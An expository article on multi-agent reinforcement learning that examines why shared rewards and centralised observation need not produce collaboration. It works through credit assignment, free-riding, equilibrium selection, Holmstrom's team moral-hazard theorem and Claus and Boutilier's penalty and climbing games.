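# Why joint rewards and centralised observations may not produce collaborative behaviour in multi-agent systems

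## The assumption and the terms needed to test it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. When the programs are meant to work as a team, designers often give them all the same reward, and often let the programs, or the algorithm that trains them, see everything that happens. They expect collaboration to follow. Testing that expectation requires both experiments and clear definitions, as a small simulated chase shows.

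*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) tests whether high-scoring pursuers work together. Three pursuers chase one evader, which is faster than any of them, on a flat, bounded field. Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, a public version of this environment, awards 10 points for hitting the evader and takes 10 from the evader. The paper's variant gives every pursuer the same fixed reward whenever any one of them touches the evader, even if the others are on the far side of the field.

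Frequent catches don't show that trained pursuers are collaborating, because three pursuers that each run straight at the evader, without observing one another, will also catch it sometimes and will often arrive together. Surrounding the evader isn't conclusive either. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, point out that encirclement can arise from simple rules that each hunter follows independently. Their test, for pairs of hunters on a grid, requires the pair to capture more together than each member would with a random partner, and to catch prey together, or flank it from opposite sides, more often than randomly moving hunters do. They also swap in a partner from a different training run and measure how much slower the captures become. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a further sign of collaboration. Its pursuers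 shifted position as their teammates moved and occasionally backed away from the evader to keep the formation intact, which a pursuer that only chases would never do.

Collaboration here means agents adapting their actions to one another in ways that raise the team's score, which Barton and colleagues call "performance enhancing coordination". Pursuers that coordinate their movements but catch nothing do not meet this definition, and neither do pursuers that score well while ignoring each other.

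### Agents, rewards and returns

Each pursuer is an agent, a program that takes in an observation and picks an action at each step. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. After every step, the environment produces a new situation and a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. One run of the chase is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …. With several agents, both the reward and the next situation depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step.

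A shared reward is one number computed from the team's result and given in full to every agent. For n agents,

r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ,

which is also, up to the choice of letters, how Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, write it. The total of this number over an episode is the team return. "In full" is doing some work here. If the designers split a bounty of 30 points among the pursuers according to who did most, each pursuer would gain from a larger slice, and the reward would no longer be shared in this sense. Nor is it enough for the agents' goals to look alike. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, contrast two agents that both want a prize only one can win with two teammates who win it together or not at all. Only the teammates have identical objectives.

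An individual reward depends on what one agent itself achieved, such as 10 points for its own touches and nothing for anyone else's. A mixed reward combines the two, say half from a pursuer's own touches and half from the team's. (The literature also uses "mixed" more broadly. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, apply it to any scheme in which the agents' rewards are neither identical nor strictly opposed, which takes in most individual rewards too.)

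The choice between shared and individual rewards changes which strategy is best. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources, with a small penalty for every step that passes. Under a shared reward, the best plan is to divide the resources to finish quickly. Under individual rewards, an agent can earn more by first taking the items nearest its partner, because the ones nearest itself will still be there afterwards. The whole job then takes longer.

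Designers must also decide which team result to reward. *s$^3$* (2026), a method for training teams of language models, counts a team as successful if at least one member reaches the correct final answer. It rejects the average over members because an average rewards each agent for its own correct answer, which encourages all of them to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. Every agent could receive either score in full as its reward, but the two scores encourage different behaviour.

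The field tends to define cooperation by how agents are rewarded. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines cooperative learning as learning in which all agents share a single, joint reward. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) calls a task "fully-cooperative" when all agents receive identical reward signals. These are good definitions of a kind of task, but they don't describe how the agents behave, and the agents in a "fully cooperative" team may take no notice of one another.

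### Three things called centralised observation

"The agents can see everything" may describe any of three arrangements, and they differ in who has the information and when.

A centralised controller is a single learner that receives all the agents' observations and chooses all their actions. Amato explains that this turns the team problem into a single-agent one, to which standard methods apply. However, the number of joint actions grows rapidly with the number of agents. Three pursuers with five moves each have 125 joint actions, and ten agents with ten moves each have ten billion. Centralised control can still be practical. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, controlled all its units with one central agent. With only one decision-maker, collaboration has to mean that the controller steers each pursuer in light of where it is sending the others.

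Agents trained with a centralised critic still act separately. During training, a critic predicts how much return will follow, and the learning algorithm uses the prediction to correct the policy. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent a critic of the form Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x can contain every agent's observations and a₁, …, a_N are their actions. The policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), takes in only the agent's own observation oᵢ. They used this critic because teammates who are still learning make the environment seem to change from an agent's point of view, and a critic that takes their actions into account avoids that problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the critic can use information the agents will lack because it is not needed after training. Barton and colleagues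 trained their pursuers by this method, so each trained pursuer acts on its own observation, however much information its critic had.

The remaining arrangement pools information while the agents act. The agents either send each other their observations at every step or all see the same thing to begin with, and each then chooses its own action. Amato notes that the standard model of this case does not specify whether a central controller or the separate agents choose the actions. If the agents learn separately, he adds, they need further coordination to make sure they learn the same policy. Two pursuers who both see the whole field, and know that the evader can escape left or right, may both cover the left, leaving the right open.

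Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Strictly, a joint-action learner observes the other agents' actions and learns the value of combinations of actions, but chooses only its own action. Maisonhaute and colleagues found the label applied to what is really a centralised controller, and Barton and colleagues apply it to agents with centralised critics. Any claim about centralisation is therefore worth checking for which parts of the system receive what information, and whether they still receive it after training.

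### The assumption as five claims

*Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the assumption almost without qualification. It argues that cooperative learning is "straightforward" if every agent receives the central reward and knows the joint state and action, because all agents then have full information to find an optimal solution. Current work with language models often takes a similar approach. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team on one collective advantage, which measures how much better an outcome was than a baseline, and does not try to determine what each agent contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes other systems that train every agent on the team's outcome.

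This is not a foolish thing to do. *Avalon-M1* points to agents that trained on the team reward alone and matched more elaborate methods on StarCraft benchmarks, and to teams in a hide-and-seek game that developed a division of labour. But the step from "same reward, full view" to "collaboration" contains several claims, and they are not equally safe:

1. Equal rewards remove conflicts of interest among the agents.
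2. The best joint strategy is then stable, because no agent can gain by leaving it.
3. Learning finds that strategy.
4. Carrying it out requires the agents to collaborate.
5. The collaborative behaviour persists with new partners and new incentives.

Claim 1 is nearly true by definition. As Maisonhaute and colleagues put it, an agent with a shared reward cannot improve its own return without also improving the others'. Claim 2 follows, because if one agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, the team return would also rise, so the original strategies would not have been the best. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium when no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The argument does not rule out other equilibria, and formal results show how much trouble these can cause.

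Claim 3 is less secure. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents collecting resources for a shared reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it, which is a mistake. In the same step agent B, out of A's sight, picks one up, and both receive +1. A's learning algorithm now makes walking away more likely. This is the problem of credit assignment, working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward. It gets worse as the team grows, because most of a large team's reward has little to do with any one member. Claims 1 and 2 still hold, since the agents' interests don't conflict and a best strategy exists, but the agents may fail to learn it.

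Claim 4 depends on the task. In Atif and Atif's grid world, one hunter can capture prey alone, so the task allows teamwork without requiring it, and a good score is very weak evidence of collaboration. Barton and colleagues gave their evader a top speed 25% higher than the pursuers', which makes solo capture extremely difficult, but they still measured the pursuers' influence on one another separately instead of inferring it from the score.

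Claim 5 concerns what happens after training. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a separate challenge, even when the partners have exactly the same goal. An agent may have adapted closely to its training teammates' habits, which are not part of the reward.

Experiments on shared rewards therefore provide evidence about different claims. If two learners in a small game settle on a mediocre outcome, that counts against claim 3. If agents in a high-scoring team ignore their teammates, that counts against claim 4. If a language model trained with a team later acts in its own interest in a game with private payoffs, that counts against claim 5, but the first four claims may still hold. Treating all these results as evidence that "shared rewards don't work" confuses separate problems, as does treating a high team return as proof that they do.

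### Four failures that look alike from outside

A pursuer that stands still while the others run might be helping by blocking an escape route, or it might have one of several problems.

An agent that contributes little may be a lazy agent, meaning that training never taught it to contribute, whether or not idleness benefits it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals. One player becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so it learns not to shoot. It gains nothing from this, since more goals would raise its reward as much as its partner's. The paper reports the same pattern under a centralised controller, where one agent was active and the other was discouraged from learning because its clumsy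 attempts hindered the first.

Free-riding means contributing less because effort has a private cost while the benefit is shared. Say that joining the chase costs a pursuer 3 points of energy, which it alone pays, and raises the chance of a 10-point catch by 20 percentage points. Joining is then worth 2 points to each pursuer and 6 to the three together. The group comes out 3 points ahead, but the one that joined is 1 point down, so it stays put. Now let all three pursuers bear the cost equally, 1 point each. Joining brings everyone a net gain of 1, and the reason to hang back disappears. *s$^3$* charges for effort in roughly this way. Its reward is

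R = S · (1 − 0.25 · min(1, T / NL)),

where S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, T is the amount of text that all N agents generated, and NL is the team's total allowance. Every agent feels the cost of every other agent's verbosity. The charge applies only to successes, since charging failures would reward a failing team for giving up early.

Defection is broader than free-riding and means choosing what is better for oneself and worse for the group. The free-riding pursuer defects by doing too little, but an agent can also defect while working hard. Because the gatherer is rewarded only for the items it collects itself, it heads for those next to its partner, which slows the whole job.

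Agents can coordinate poorly even when none of them is selfish, because they may follow sensible rules that are incompatible. Driving on the left is safe if everyone does it, and so is driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues adapted two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to different national rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One copy yielded to the right and the other to the left. The adapted pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unadapted models.

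A truly shared payoff rules out only one of these failures, defection. Suppose every agent's payoff is the same function u of the joint action. If one agent switches to an action that is better for itself, u rises, so every other agent gains the same amount and the total payoff of the n agents rises by n times that amount. No action can therefore be better for the agent and worse for the group. An agent can still do harm because it misjudges the situation or learned a bad habit in training, but that harm also falls on the agent itself, so it is error rather than defection.

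A report of strict defection among agents with a "shared" reward therefore means that their payoffs were not identical. The agents may have used up something of their own, such as energy, that the shared reward did not count. The designers may have divided the reward by contribution, or given each pursuer a bonus for its own closeness to the evader. This bonus is a common training aid, and it makes payoffs unequal unless the designers sum it over the whole team, as in Atif and Atif's team-reward methods. Or the agents may have trained under a shared reward and then faced a task with individual payoffs.

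## What theory guarantees when agents share a payoff

When every agent has the same payoff, the best joint strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can improve the payoff by changing only its own strategy. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner made this point in 1972, and *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) calls it obvious. But a Nash equilibrium may still be a poor joint strategy.

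### A good equilibrium and a bad one

Suppose two pursuers can corner the evader at a north gate for 10 points or at a south gate for 6. Blocking a gate takes both of them. They choose at the same time, and each receives the full team score.

| | Second goes north | Second goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes north** | 10 | 0 |
| **First goes south** | 0 | 6 |

Both going north is an equilibrium, and so is both going south. If both are at the south gate and one switches alone, the team drops from 6 points to 0, so neither has a reason to move, even though both would prefer to be at the north gate together. Both going south would still be an equilibrium if it were worth only a hundredth of a point, so there is no general limit on how far an equilibrium can fall below the best outcome. In a third equilibrium, each pursuer goes north with probability 3/8. Its partner then expects 3.75 points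 at either gate and can't do better by favouring one.

Anyone who can write out the whole payoff table can pick the largest entry. But the table grows exponentially with the number of agents, and in a game that lasts many steps, each row must represent a complete plan covering everything the agent might observe. Emmons and colleagues give this as the reason practical methods search locally. These methods start from some joint strategy and make small improvements, so what matters in practice is where those improvements lead.

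### Person-by-person optimality

Economists and control engineers studied agents with a shared payoff long before anyone trained agents to pursue a target. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Each member follows a decision rule that maps its observations to its actions.

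Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, calls a set of rules "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member can raise the team's expected utility by changing its own rule alone. Later writers usually say "person-by-person optimal". In symbols, if Q is the team's expected utility and δᵢ is member i's rule, the rules δ* qualify when

Q(δ₁*, …, δᵢ*, …, δ_N*) ≥ Q(δ₁*, …, δᵢ, …, δ_N*)

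for every member i and every alternative rule δᵢ. This is a Nash equilibrium under another name. It is much easier to check than full optimality, since it only requires looking at one member at a time, and the useful question is when it is enough.

Varaiya answers that, for a finite number of possible situations, every person-by-person satisfactory rule is optimal if the problem is suitably convex and differentiable. If no member can raise the team's utility by changing its own decision alone, and the utility is differentiable, then its slope is zero in every direction, including those in which several members change their decisions together. Convexity of the problem ensures that such a point is a global maximum.

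Both conditions matter. If a team's output is the smaller of two efforts, each between 0 and 1, the output function has no separate peaks, but it is not smooth where the efforts are equal. When both efforts are 0.3, neither member can raise the output alone, although the output is highest when both efforts are 1. The gate example fails for a different reason. If the pursuers go north with probabilities p and q, their expected score is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q), which is smooth but saddle-shaped, with one high corner at each gate.

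Radner proved the best-known theorem of this kind. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates it for costs that are convex and differentiable in the members' decisions. The paper notes that one of the theorem's technical conditions fails in some applications, which led later researchers to relax that condition.

Finding optimal rules is harder when one member's actions affect what another observes. Varaiya describes a case with normally distributed uncertainty, linear observations and a quadratic payoff, in which linear rules are optimal as long as the members' observations do not depend on one another's actions. When they do, the optimal rule may not be linear. Pursuers always face this harder problem, because every move changes what their teammates see. In 1972 Varaiya found almost no general results for such teams.

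### Where gradient learning ends up

Learning theory has since supplied some guarantees. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected return. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when several agents do this at once, each to raise its own expected return.

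Their result covers games in which a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every agent's incentives. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ for the other agents' policies. In a Markov potential game, whenever agent i alone switches from policy πᵢ′ to πᵢ,

Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

A team with a shared reward is a special case of a potential game, because the agents' common expected return can serve as the potential function Φ.

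The proof uses the fact that Φ and Vᵢ have the same slope with respect to agent i's policy, so the agents' separate updates amount to one uphill step on Φ. A long series of small uphill steps must reach a point where Φ is nearly flat. When the other agents' policies are held fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which any flat point is an optimum. So where Φ is nearly flat, no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

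Policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. With exact gradients, the agents reach one within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If they estimate the gradients from sampled episodes and keep exploring a little at random, the bound becomes proportional to 1/ε⁶. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and very small update steps. It also assumes that every agent observes the state and sets its action probabilities directly, without a neural network.

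The theorem requires a learning rate smaller than anyone would choose. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents spreading themselves over four locations, with rewards that were not identical. The theorem required a rate of about 0.00000001, but they used 0.0001. The agents still reached the expected equilibrium in every run. With a rate of 0.001, they did not converge consistently.

However, a team may not reach its best strategy even when those assumptions hold. Leonardos and colleagues note that the agents reach a stationary point of Φ, which is "not necessarily" its maximum. The agents see the whole state and learn without error, but they can still end up in a bad equilibrium, even if they share a reward.

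In the gate example, the slope of the expected score is 16q − 6 for the first pursuer and 16p − 6 for the second, so each becomes more likely to go north if its partner goes north more than 3/8 of the time. With exact slopes and small steps, the pursuers end up at the north gate if p + q starts above 3/4 and at the south gate if it starts below. A pair that starts with even odds gets the 10 points. If p and q start at random values between 0 and 1, about 28% of pairs end up at the south gate and get 6 points.

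In this game, fewer pairs end up at the south gate when it is worth less. If it were worth 1 point, fewer than 2% would end up there. This isn't true of every game. In the climbing game, a three-action game that researchers use as a test, heavy penalties for mismatched choices push agents away from the best pair of actions when they start out choosing each action with equal probability.

### Teams of identical copies

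Designers often train one policy and give a copy to every agent. The copies can still act differently because they observe different things. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the agents in a common-payoff game are interchangeable, and no small change to their shared strategy raises the payoff, then they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy alone, even by a large amount.

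To see why, suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action. Instead, let every copy shift a tiny probability d towards that action. The chance that exactly one agent's behaviour changes is roughly proportional to d, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to d² and becomes negligible as d shrinks. When exactly one agent changes, the team gains on average. A small shared change would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the starting assumption.

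The agents need only be interchangeable before they learn where they will start, so the environment can be asymmetric. The result also holds approximately when payoffs differ slightly. But the policy must be able to move a tiny amount of probability onto a single action, which a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution can't do. The learner must also have reached a local optimum, which may be impossible to verify.

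This stability means that retraining one copy while the others stay the same cannot improve the team, so at least two have to change together. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 points if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both must follow the same strategy, with nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is toss a coin each, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either group earns an average of 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin. If one taxi serves the group going to work 60% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, the average rises to 1.52, and it keeps rising as they specialise further, until each taxi serves only one group.

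Agents that share a strategy sometimes do best by not attempting the highest-scoring plan. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 point if all of them choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. Robots with a common strategy can only get the one-b, nine-c combination by chance. If each picks b with probability 1/10 and otherwise picks c, they succeed about 39% of the time. Even if success earned 2 points, they would average only 0.77, so they would do better to stay with a. A team of agents with the same strategy can therefore fail to divide its labour even when its members have no conflict of interest and its learning algorithm has found the best strategy they can share.

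### One controller, and what it costs

A centralised controller avoids these traps. Suppose both pursuers go south. If each independently switches to north 1% of the time, they usually switch at different moments, and the average score falls from 6 to about 5.88. A controller can instead send both north together 1% of the time, which raises the average to 6.04. It doesn't get stuck at the south gate because it can move from both going south to both going north without passing through the mismatches.

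This is why full centralisation looks sufficient. In 1996 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier described teams in a shared world as multi-agent Markov decision processes. All the agents in this model have the same information, as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. If one controller chooses all their actions, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that can see the state it is in. Leonardos and colleagues point out that a single agent may have several optimal policies, but all of them have the same value. A team, however, can have equilibria of different values, as in the gates example.

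The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For five agents with ten actions each, separate policies need 50 action probabilities per state, while a controller that treats every joint action as a separate option has 100,000 options to compare. Trying each option ten times in a single state would take a million attempts. A neural network can need far fewer by generalising across similar combinations, but then the simple guarantee no longer applies. A controller can also learn badly in practice, as happened in Sunehag and colleagues' experiments when one of its two agents stayed idle.

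A controller also needs every agent's observations at every step. If the agents can't communicate that much, finding the best joint policy becomes far harder. Bernstein and colleagues measured the difference with complexity classes, which sort problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Their results are for a fixed number of agents and episodes with fewer steps than the environment has states:

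- One decision-maker that sees the state faces a P-complete problem, which a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially.
- One decision-maker with only partial observations faces a PSPACE-complete problem, which probably has no polynomial-time solution.
- Two or more agents with separate partial observations face a NEXP-complete problem. This provably has no polynomial-time solution, and in the worst case it most likely takes doubly exponential time.

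With three or more agents, the last result holds even if their combined observations would reveal the state exactly. So a team that could pool all its observations would have a tractable problem, while the same team with the same reward but no way to pool them has one of the hardest problems in the list.

The proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from. Bernstein and colleagues turned a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill an enormous grid when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers couldn't both belong to one legal tiling. An agent doesn't know which square its partner sees, so its answer has to work for every square the partner might have. The agents can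 be sure of losing nothing only if both have worked out the same solution to the entire grid. A controller that saw both squares would only have to find two compatible tiles.

These are worst cases, and some kinds of task are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete, which is probably still intractable but much less severe, when two conditions hold: the agents' observations together reveal the state, and no agent's actions affect what happens to another agent or what that agent observes. A chase doesn't meet both conditions.

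A centralised critic doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the trained policies still act on separate observations.

### Holmstrom's theorem on divided output

People who work together rarely have identical payoffs, because they divide what the team earns and each bears the cost of their own effort. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that when nobody can observe individual effort, no way of dividing the whole output leads everyone to work as hard as would be best for the group.

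Suppose n ≥ 2 agents each choose an effort aᵢ at a private cost vᵢ(aᵢ) and together produce an output x(a). Agent i receives a payment sᵢ(x) that depends only on the output, and the payments always add up to x. Output rises with each effort, with constant or diminishing returns, costs rise at a constant or increasing rate, and all these functions are smooth. Let a* be the efforts that maximise the total surplus, x(a) − Σvᵢ(aᵢ), and assume that every effort in a* is positive. The theorem is that no such payment rule makes a* a Nash equilibrium.

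Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a complete proof. In slightly simplified form it runs as follows:

1. Start from a*, with output x*, and pick a small amount ε. Any agent, acting alone, can cut its effort just enough to lower the output by ε.
2. At a*, an extra unit of any agent's effort costs exactly as much as it produces, because otherwise a different effort would give a larger surplus. The cut therefore saves the agent about ε.
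3. To deter agent i, its payment must fall by at least as much as it saves, so sᵢ(x*) − sᵢ(x* − ε) must be at least about ε.
4. The output is x* − ε whoever shirked, so this must hold for all n agents at once. Adding up the n conditions, total payments must fall by about nε.
5. But total payments equal output, which fell by only ε. For n of 2 or more and a small enough ε, this is a contradiction.

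The argument works for any payment rule, including one with sudden jumps. Rasmusen (1987) explains the intuition in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. An agent that shirks gets the whole benefit of its reduced effort but shares the lost output with everyone else.

Suppose four agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, each receives a quarter of it, and an effort of e has a private cost of e²/2. Each agent's marginal benefit from effort is 1/4 and its marginal cost is e, so it chooses e = 1/4. Total output is 1, total cost is 4 × 1/32 = 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. The efficient effort is 1, where the marginal cost equals the full unit of output. Output is then 4, total cost is 2, and the surplus is 2. Larger teams do worse relative to the efficient outcome. With n agents and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 1/n, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n), which is always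 below 1, while the efficient surplus is n/2.

Better learning wouldn't help these agents. Their game has a potential, Φ = Σe/4 − Σe²/2, which peaks when every effort is 1/4, so agents that learn to maximise it will each do a quarter of the work they should.

If each agent instead receives the whole output, less its own cost, an extra unit of effort earns it 1, so it chooses an effort of 1 and the surplus returns to 2. A partnership couldn't afford this, because it would have to pay out 16 from an output of 4. A training algorithm has no such budget, since its rewards are numbers that it can copy to every agent.

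Holmstrom's remedy was to stop requiring that payments add up to the output. In the example, the partners could agree to take 0.9 each if the output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects the others to work then nets 0.4 by working and nothing by shirking. But somebody has to keep the leftover output, and Rasmusen points out that after a bad result all the partners would want to abandon the contract and share the output. The scheme also creates a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because an agent working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to reach the threshold.

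Rasmusen found an exception to the theorem. If the partners are sufficiently averse to risk, or have enough to lose, they can divide the whole output and still work efficiently by agreeing to punish members at random whenever output falls short. This exception is unlikely to matter for standard reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward and so is risk-neutral.

### When the theorem applies to learning agents

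Dividing a reward does no harm by itself. If four agents each receive a quarter of the team's score and have no individual penalties, they still rank the joint actions in the same order. A problem arises when a designer divides or averages the score but deducts the full penalty for each agent's own use of energy, time or computation. Averaging the penalties across the agents as well removes the problem, and so does giving every agent the full score. Experiments can test how closely trained agents with individual penalties follow this prediction.

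However, the efficient level of effort depends on what the designers count. In the example, the surplus counts the output once. But if each agent's payoff matters for its own sake, as it would if the agents worked for four different owners, then an output that all four receive in full should count four times. The best effort is then 4, which leaves each agent with 8 points, compared with 3.5 when they all choose an effort of 1.

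Radner, Myerson and Maskin analysed a partnership of this kind, in which the probability that a joint project succeeds is the sum of two partners' efforts, a₁ and a₂. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of a costs the partner who makes it qa². If q is 4, each partner chooses an effort of 1/8 and expects a net payoff of 0.1875. If both doubled their effort, each would expect 0.25. The pursuer that stays put to save energy is in the same position, because joining the chase would benefit the three pursuers together but not the pursuer itself. Giving each agent the full team reward therefore prevents free-riding on the team's score, but an agent can still ignore how its effort affects the other agents' welfare.

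### Which equilibrium learners reach

If agents have identical payoffs and no individual penalties, the main remaining question is which equilibrium they will reach. Leonardos and colleagues list two parts of this question as open problems for Markov potential games: how much worse than the best outcome an equilibrium can be, and whether most starting points lead to deterministic policies.

Emmons and colleagues tested how often two search methods find the best strategy that all players can share. They generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. On each game, they ran a standard local optimiser and a model of how strategies spread through a population, ten times each from random starting points. They counted the best result from these 20 runs as the best known solution, though it may fall short of the true optimum. The two methods performed almost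 identically. In small games with random payoffs, a single run found the best known solution up to 93% of the time. In larger games, and in games that pay most when everyone picks the same action, the rate fell to as little as 24%. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time, so restarting the search is a simple safeguard.

In 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on their size, the best known solution involved random choices. Like the coin-tossing taxis, those teams could have done better if two members had changed their strategies at the same time, each in a different way.

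Both search methods used exact payoffs. Agents that learn by trial and error have to estimate payoffs from samples while their partners' behaviour keeps changing, and no general theorem predicts which equilibrium they will reach.

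## Experiments in small games with identical payoffs

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a very simple case of learning from samples. Two agents repeatedly play the same one-step game and receive identical payoffs. Neither knows the payoff table at the start.

The agents use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action. After every round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received. An independent learner ignores its partner and keeps one estimate for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner sees its partner's actions. It keeps an estimate for every combination of its own action and its partner's, and counts how often the partner has chosen each action. It values each of its own actions by averaging the estimates for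 the combinations that include that action, weighted by those counts.

Both kinds of learner choose almost at random at first and gradually settle on whichever action they estimate to be best. A number called the temperature, T, controls this. The probability of choosing an action with estimated value Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), so high temperatures make all actions about equally likely. Claus and Boutilier started one run at a temperature of 10,000, where even a 41-point difference in value changes the odds by less than half a per cent, and lowered the temperature as play went on.

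### Seeing the partner's actions

In the first game, each agent has two actions, and both agents get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Over 100 trials, both kinds of learner soon learned to match. The independent learners settled on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. The joint-action learners did only slightly better, even though Claus and Boutilier had given them far more information.

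A joint-action learner reduces its extra information to nearly the same value estimate that an independent learner computes. Suppose the partner chooses each of two actions half the time. A joint-action learner learns that matching gives a reward of 10 and mismatching gives 0, but when it weights these rewards by the partner's choices, it values both of its own actions at 5. An independent learner also gets 5, by averaging the rewards it receives for each action.

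This matters more in the penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **First plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First plays C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3, and B averages 2/3. B therefore looks best whenever k is below −8. When k is −100, A and C average −30 each. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made joint-action learners less likely to reach the payoff of 10, and that a penalty of −100 made them almost certain to settle on the payoff of 2. Independent learners followed the same general pattern.

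By then the joint-action learners had learned the payoff table, including the two entries of 10. They kept receiving a payoff of 2 because their exploration rule rated each action by its expected payoff given the partner's past play, and the partner had been playing B.

Observation did help once Claus and Boutilier changed the exploration rule. In a preliminary experiment with k at −10, agents using ordinary exploration sometimes settled on a payoff of 10 and sometimes on 2. Claus and Boutilier first valued each action by the most it could earn with the right partner action. This did badly because A and C can both earn 10, and neither agent considered which one the other was choosing. The researchers then multiplied that best payoff by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, and the agents reached 10 every time. Agents using an equal mixture of best payoff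 and ordinary expected payoff also reached 10 every time, and earned more while learning.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's other well-known example is the climbing game:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair is obviously A and A. But early in learning, the first agent faces a partner that picks each action about a third of the time, so its average payoffs are:

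- A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

The second agent's averages for A, B and C are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore start to favour C, and the more they choose it, the less often they receive the 11. If the second agent split its other choices evenly between B and C, it would have to play A more than 61% of the time for A to be the first agent's best choice.

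When both agents play C, the payoff is 5, but this isn't an equilibrium. If the first agent tries B while its partner is still playing C, the payoff rises to 6, so it switches. The second agent then does better by switching to B as well, which raises the payoff to 7. Neither agent can improve on this alone, because a change by just one of them yields 6, 0 or −30. They would get 11 only if both switched to A at the same time. The run that Claus and Boutilier plotted, over about 2,500 rounds, followed this path from both agents playing C to both playing B.

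Joint-action learners can be slow to make the climb. After the first agent has switched to B, the second still has a long record of it playing C, and must see it play B many times before its own estimates change. Claus and Boutilier had some success in early tests with agents that counted only recent rounds.

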